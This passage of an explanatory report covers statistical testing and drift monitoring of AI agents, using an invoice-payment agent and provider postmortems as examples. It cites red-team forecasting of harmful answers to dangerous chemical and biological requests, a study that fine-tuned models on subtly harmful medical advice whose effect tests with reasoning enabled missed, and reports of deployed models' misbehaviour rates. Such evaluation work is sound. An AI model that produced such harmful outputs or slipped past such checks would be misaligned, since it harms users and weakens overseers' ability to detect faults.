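But the rule of three still applies to the second group. Finding no failures in 1,000 cases still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimate for all invoices and twice the bound from 2,000 randomly chosen cases with no failures. The small estimate is believable only if testers have another reason to think the agent won't misdirect payments to accounts on file. For example, the payment software might insert the account number itself, although the agent could still open the wrong supplier's record.

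Importance sampling extends this to cases that don't fall into neat groups. Testers weight each failure by how common such a case is in use, $u(x)$, divided by how common it is in the test, $t(x)$:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\,\frac{u(x_i)}{t(x_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, new-account invoices have a weight of 0.02 and the others have a weight of 1.98. A single failure on an ordinary invoice would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, ten times as much as all ten new-account failures combined. The method works well only when testers correctly identify which kinds of cases are likely to fail.

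### Rebuilding past accidents

Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and scenario tests in addition to road driving. One such method is to rebuild past fatal crashes in a simulator, put the software in place of one of the drivers and count how many crashes the software avoids. A few hundred crash records can replace billions of uneventful miles. The invoice vendor could do the same with past frauds against its customers.

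If people's death rate is $r_h$ and the software avoids a share $a$ of their crashes, its own rate is

$$r=(1-a)\,r_h+r_{\text{new}}$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ covers crashes that a person would not have had. Avoiding 90% of human crashes would reduce the rate from 1.09 to about 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. If the software also caused one death of a new kind per 100 million miles, the total would be about 1.11, slightly worse than people's rate. Records of human crashes can't supply an estimate of $r_{\text{new}}$, because none of them involved the software. The simulation must also assume how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

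### Extrapolating from the worst cases

When a language model passes every test case, testers can learn more by measuring how close each case came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that each request produces a harmful answer. A request that looks safe in one run may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs.

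Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that under certain conditions

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers fit them to the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve to a larger number of requests.

Suppose the worst invoice in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a misdirected payment, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by 25%, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another 25% with each further tenfold increase in the number of invoices, it reaches 3.89 at 100,000, so the worst invoice in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance. The testers can make this estimate without seeing a misdirected payment on an invoice that bad.

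Jones and colleagues tested this on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

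A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test alone gives no forecast. The main practical difficulty is measuring the small probabilities. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. But an agent can misdirect a payment through many sequences of steps, so testers might need tens of thousands of runs per invoice to measure a chance of 0.01%.

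The method also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and that the risk rises smoothly towards the worst requests. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that digital systems often fail because of a particular combination of events, without any gradual increase in stress. If one supplier's name triggers a fault, the fault may not show up in the scores for other suppliers' invoices.

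### Adding evidence about the design

Operators rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that the agent's developer has a good record, or that a separate program checks every payment. Littlewood and Strigini combine such beliefs with a clean test using Bayes' rule. After $t_0$ clean cases, the probability that the next $t$ will also be clean is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

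where $a$ and $b$ describe the belief before the test. For someone with no prior knowledge, $a=1$ and $b=0$. After 2,000 clean invoices, this person should expect another 2,000 clean ones with a probability of only 50%.

If $a$ stays at 1, $b$ works like a count of clean cases already seen. An operator whose knowledge of the design is worth 100,000 clean cases would have the equivalent of 102,000 after the test. Almost all of the operator's confidence would come from the prior belief, which therefore needs good evidence of its own.

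A developer's record provides only limited assurance. If ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Detailed safety analyses can also mislead. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

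Engineers have also tried writing several versions of a program and using the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail independently once in a million cases, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions handled a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every version, as a blurred invoice might be for three different language models. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would require as much testing as before.

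A small, fixed safeguard is a better source of prior evidence. For example, engineers can fully examine ordinary code that rejects every account not on file, which they can't do with a language model. The remaining risk is that the file is wrong or that the agent can change it.

### What noise adds

Suppose a tester uses synthetic noise to make the bank-details lookup return another supplier's account, and the agent pays that account in 30 of 100 attempts. No past invoice had this fault, so a backtest on those invoices would have missed the problem, however many it included.

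The 30% is not the failure rate in use, because that also depends on how often the lookup goes wrong:

$$\text{failure rate}=\Pr(\text{fault})\times\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{fault})$$

If the lookup returns the wrong account once in 1,000 invoices, the agent will misdirect 150 of 500,000 payments. If this happens once in ten million invoices, the vendor can expect more than 60 years to pass for each misdirected payment. Jones and colleagues warn that searches designed to provoke failures can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and still miss others.

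Operators can estimate the first factor from their logs. If a program compares 500,000 past lookups with the supplier file and finds no wrong account, the rule of three gives an upper bound of six such faults per million lookups. Multiplying by 30% gives at most about two misdirected payments per million invoices, or roughly one a year for the vendor. Operators can get this bound without auditing 500,000 payment decisions, but it covers only one cause of misdirected payments and assumes the lookups are independent. That assumption fails if an outage can corrupt thousands of lookups at once, and the logs may not show this risk because such an outage may not have happened yet.

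## Can tests on past data show that conditions have changed?

A backtest measures one system on one set of cases, but the system or the cases may change after release. Such a change is called drift. Four kinds of drift can affect the invoice agent, and rerunning the 2,000 old invoices would reveal only one of them.

| What changes | Invoice example | Would rerunning the old invoices show it? |
|---|---|---|
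| The mix of cases | Large invoices become more common | No |
| The right answer for a given case | The limit for a second signature falls to $5,000 | No |
| The system | The provider updates the model | Yes, if it affects decisions on these invoices |
| People's behaviour | Fraudsters learn what the agent pays | No |

In the earlier weighting example, the agent got 5% of large invoices and 1.25% of small ones wrong. If large invoices rose from 20% to 40% of the total, its accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.25%, even though it would still decide every old invoice the same way. The surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 followed a similar change in the mix of hospital patients.

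An old test becomes misleading when the right answer changes. If the company lowers the signature limit to $5,000, an agent that follows the new rule will lose marks until somebody updates the reference answers.

Even a change in the system shows up only if the changed part runs during the test. A replay that uses recorded tool results can't reveal a fault in the current tool.

### Measuring a change in the mix

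Operators can look for a change in the mix without waiting for outcomes. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of the test set, $p_i$, with its share of recent cases, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If large invoices go from 20% to 40% of all invoices and small ones from 80% to 60%, the index is $0.2\ln 2-0.2\ln 0.75$, or about 0.20. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one.

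These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and they ignore the number of cases. If nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average index of roughly

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

for $B$ groups, $n$ test cases and $m$ recent cases. With ten groups, 2,000 test invoices and 50 recent ones, that is 0.18. The index would exceed 0.1 more than 80% of the time and 0.25 about 20% of the time, without any real change. With 500 recent invoices, the average is only about 0.02.

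The cut-offs also don't reflect how much harm a change does. Suppose invoices that ask for payment to a new account rise from 1% to 3% of the total. If the agent misdirects 1% of these payments and no others, its misdirected payments triple, but the index is only 0.02.

### How long it takes to notice more errors

To find out whether the agent is making more mistakes, the company has to keep checking a random sample of its decisions, including payments.

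Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, so the error rate rises from $p_0=0.02$ to $p_1=0.04$. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of cases it must check is about

$$n=\left[\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right]^2\approx 390$$

At 50 checked invoices a week, this takes eight weeks. If it takes another two months to learn whether a decision was right, the alarm comes about four months after the fall.

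Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay. The table assumes that the company checks 50 invoices a week and starts a new test as soon as the last one ends.

| Chance of a false alarm per test | Cases needed | Weeks | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 20 weeks |
| 10% | 300 | 6 | 60 weeks |
| 5% | 390 | 8 | 3 years |
| 1% | 600 | 12 | 23 years |

A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect. With similar error rates, detecting a fall from 83% to 50% takes about 12 bad invoices. At 500 invoices a month, the company would need four months to find that many if it audited every invoice, or about nine months if it audited only 50 a week.

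### A running total of errors

Testing in batches wastes time when the fall begins in the middle of a batch. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, updates the evidence every week instead. With 50 checked invoices a week, the company should expect one error at 98% accuracy and two at 96%. Each week it adds the new errors $e_t$ to a running total and subtracts 1.5, the midpoint. If the total is negative, it resets it to zero:

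$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-1.5)$$

The company investigates when the total reaches a limit, here 4.

| Week | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 (alarm) |

Starting from zero, this chart takes an average of 7.5 weeks to detect a fall in accuracy to 96%, and it gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Lowering the limit to 3 cuts the average delay to 5.7 weeks but increases false alarms to about one a year. The chart detects larger falls sooner. If accuracy dropped to 90%, it would raise the alarm within two weeks about nine times in ten.

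These figures again assume that errors are independent, so several errors on one supplier's new layout could trigger the alarm by themselves.

### Repeating the tests on a schedule

A rolling backtest repeats the original test on the latest cases with known outcomes, such as the last 2,000 invoices. It can detect all four kinds of drift if testers keep the reference answers up to date, but older cases make a recent change look smaller. If accuracy fell from 98% to 96% a month ago, a four-month window would give 97.5%. A one-month window would give 96%, but with twice the standard error.

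Recent cases are worth this effort because conditions can change a lot while one model is in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

Operators can also rerun a fixed set of old cases every day or week. These cases already have reference answers, so operators don't have to wait for outcomes. Princeton University recommends regular re-evaluation to detect "silent degradation". In the earlier rerun, the agent changed 2% of its decisions when no noise was added. By the formula above, 390 fixed invoices would be enough to detect a rise to 4%. Running them with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $74.

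Comparing the two tests helps to locate the cause. If the rolling score falls but the fixed one does not, the agent is probably encountering different cases, rules or behaviour. If both fall, the system has probably changed.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three faults in the systems that run the models.

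The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their later messages were likely to go there too.

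The second fault began on 25 August. It made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

The third came from a mismatch in number precision. Anthropic's models calculate the probability of each possible next token in bf16, but software that prepares the code for the chips was converting some steps to fp32. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the calculation left out the most likely token altogether.

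Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. It did not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

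Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

The first fault was so small that it would have been hard to find anyway. Even if every misdirected request had failed, a system's accuracy would have fallen only from 98% to about 97.2%. By the formula above, detecting this drop would take about 2,100 cases. The fault would have been much easier to detect during its worst hour. Even if only half of the affected requests had failed, 40 test cases on the live service would probably have been enough. Anthropic has since said it will run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

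### Later complaints about coding agents

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in March and April 2026. This time the company had changed the software around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
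- On 16 April it told the models to keep their messages short, with at most 25 words between tool calls. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Yet Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set.

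Ordinary tests could easily have missed the other changes too. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which may never happen in a test that runs its cases without a break. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models. A company that tested Claude through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, while its programmers were using a worse agent.

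OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could switch the language in the middle of an answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also got worse when it had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions did this. Users were also connecting more tools, which makes a task harder. Part of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex, which rerunning old tasks would not show.

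All three accounts come from the companies responsible. They are good evidence that the faults existed, since a company has little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that nothing else was wrong.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known early measurement of drift in a language model shows how easily a scoring method can mislead. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a test that asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% correctly, and the June version 2.4%.

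But AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without knowing anything about primes, so the collapse could reflect a change in the model's usual guess. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's code would run exactly as written, but not whether it was correct. The June version often added explanatory text around the code, which was scored as a failure.

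When the researchers later included composite numbers, the fall in accuracy was smaller but still large, from 84% to 51%. Part of the fall occurred because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability, and concluded that it needed slightly different prompts to perform as well as before. That is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. But if a company sends the same instructions every day, its agent will still make more mistakes until somebody rewrites them.

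### How often do models change without notice?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to each endpoint and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about $0.14 a year for each endpoint, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour.

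Hourly checks need a very strict alarm threshold. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore reported a change only when the difference between one day's replies and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. Two declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. Because the threshold was strict, probably few of the 37 were due to chance, but the test may have missed smaller changes. The study did not measure whether the models' decisions got better or worse.

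Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response, so a small change in the model alters how often each one appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reruns a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence over time, much like a CUSUM chart.

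Some changes are temporary. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot setups twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, using the second run each day as a rerun baseline. When Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, the chatbot's average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The interface showed little more than a renamed option.

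Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral judgments on five days between 15 and 21 September, then returned to normal. The cause is unknown. A test on one randomly chosen day of the month would have had a five-in-six chance of missing them. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, but a comparison of all the days before and after 22 September, when Anthropic released the next model, also found a difference. The study tested consumer chatbots on questions with no agreed right answer, so its results can't show how often an agent's decisions would become wrong.

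A test also has to access the model the same way as the people who rely on it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that the average score Grok 4 gave on one prompt about pseudo-science rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks on its website but stayed at 25 through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. They had only 14 conversations in each condition. The API name also ended in "latest", so OpenAI could switch it to a new version at any time.

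Independent measurements of deployed agents are harder to find. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that agents' success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as they drift over long series of interactions. But these figures come from simulated workflows, so they are not evidence of how quickly real agents get worse.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that any measurement of drift should include a rerun baseline and state the smallest change it could detect. Kaplan gave two small open models extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether tests would reveal the effect. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew when it answered without reasoning first, but with reasoning on, its answers showed no effect even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Kaplan caused this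 drift on purpose, so it may not resemble drift after a provider's update. Still, a company that plans to reduce its agent's reasoning to save money should first rerun its fixed cases at the lower setting.
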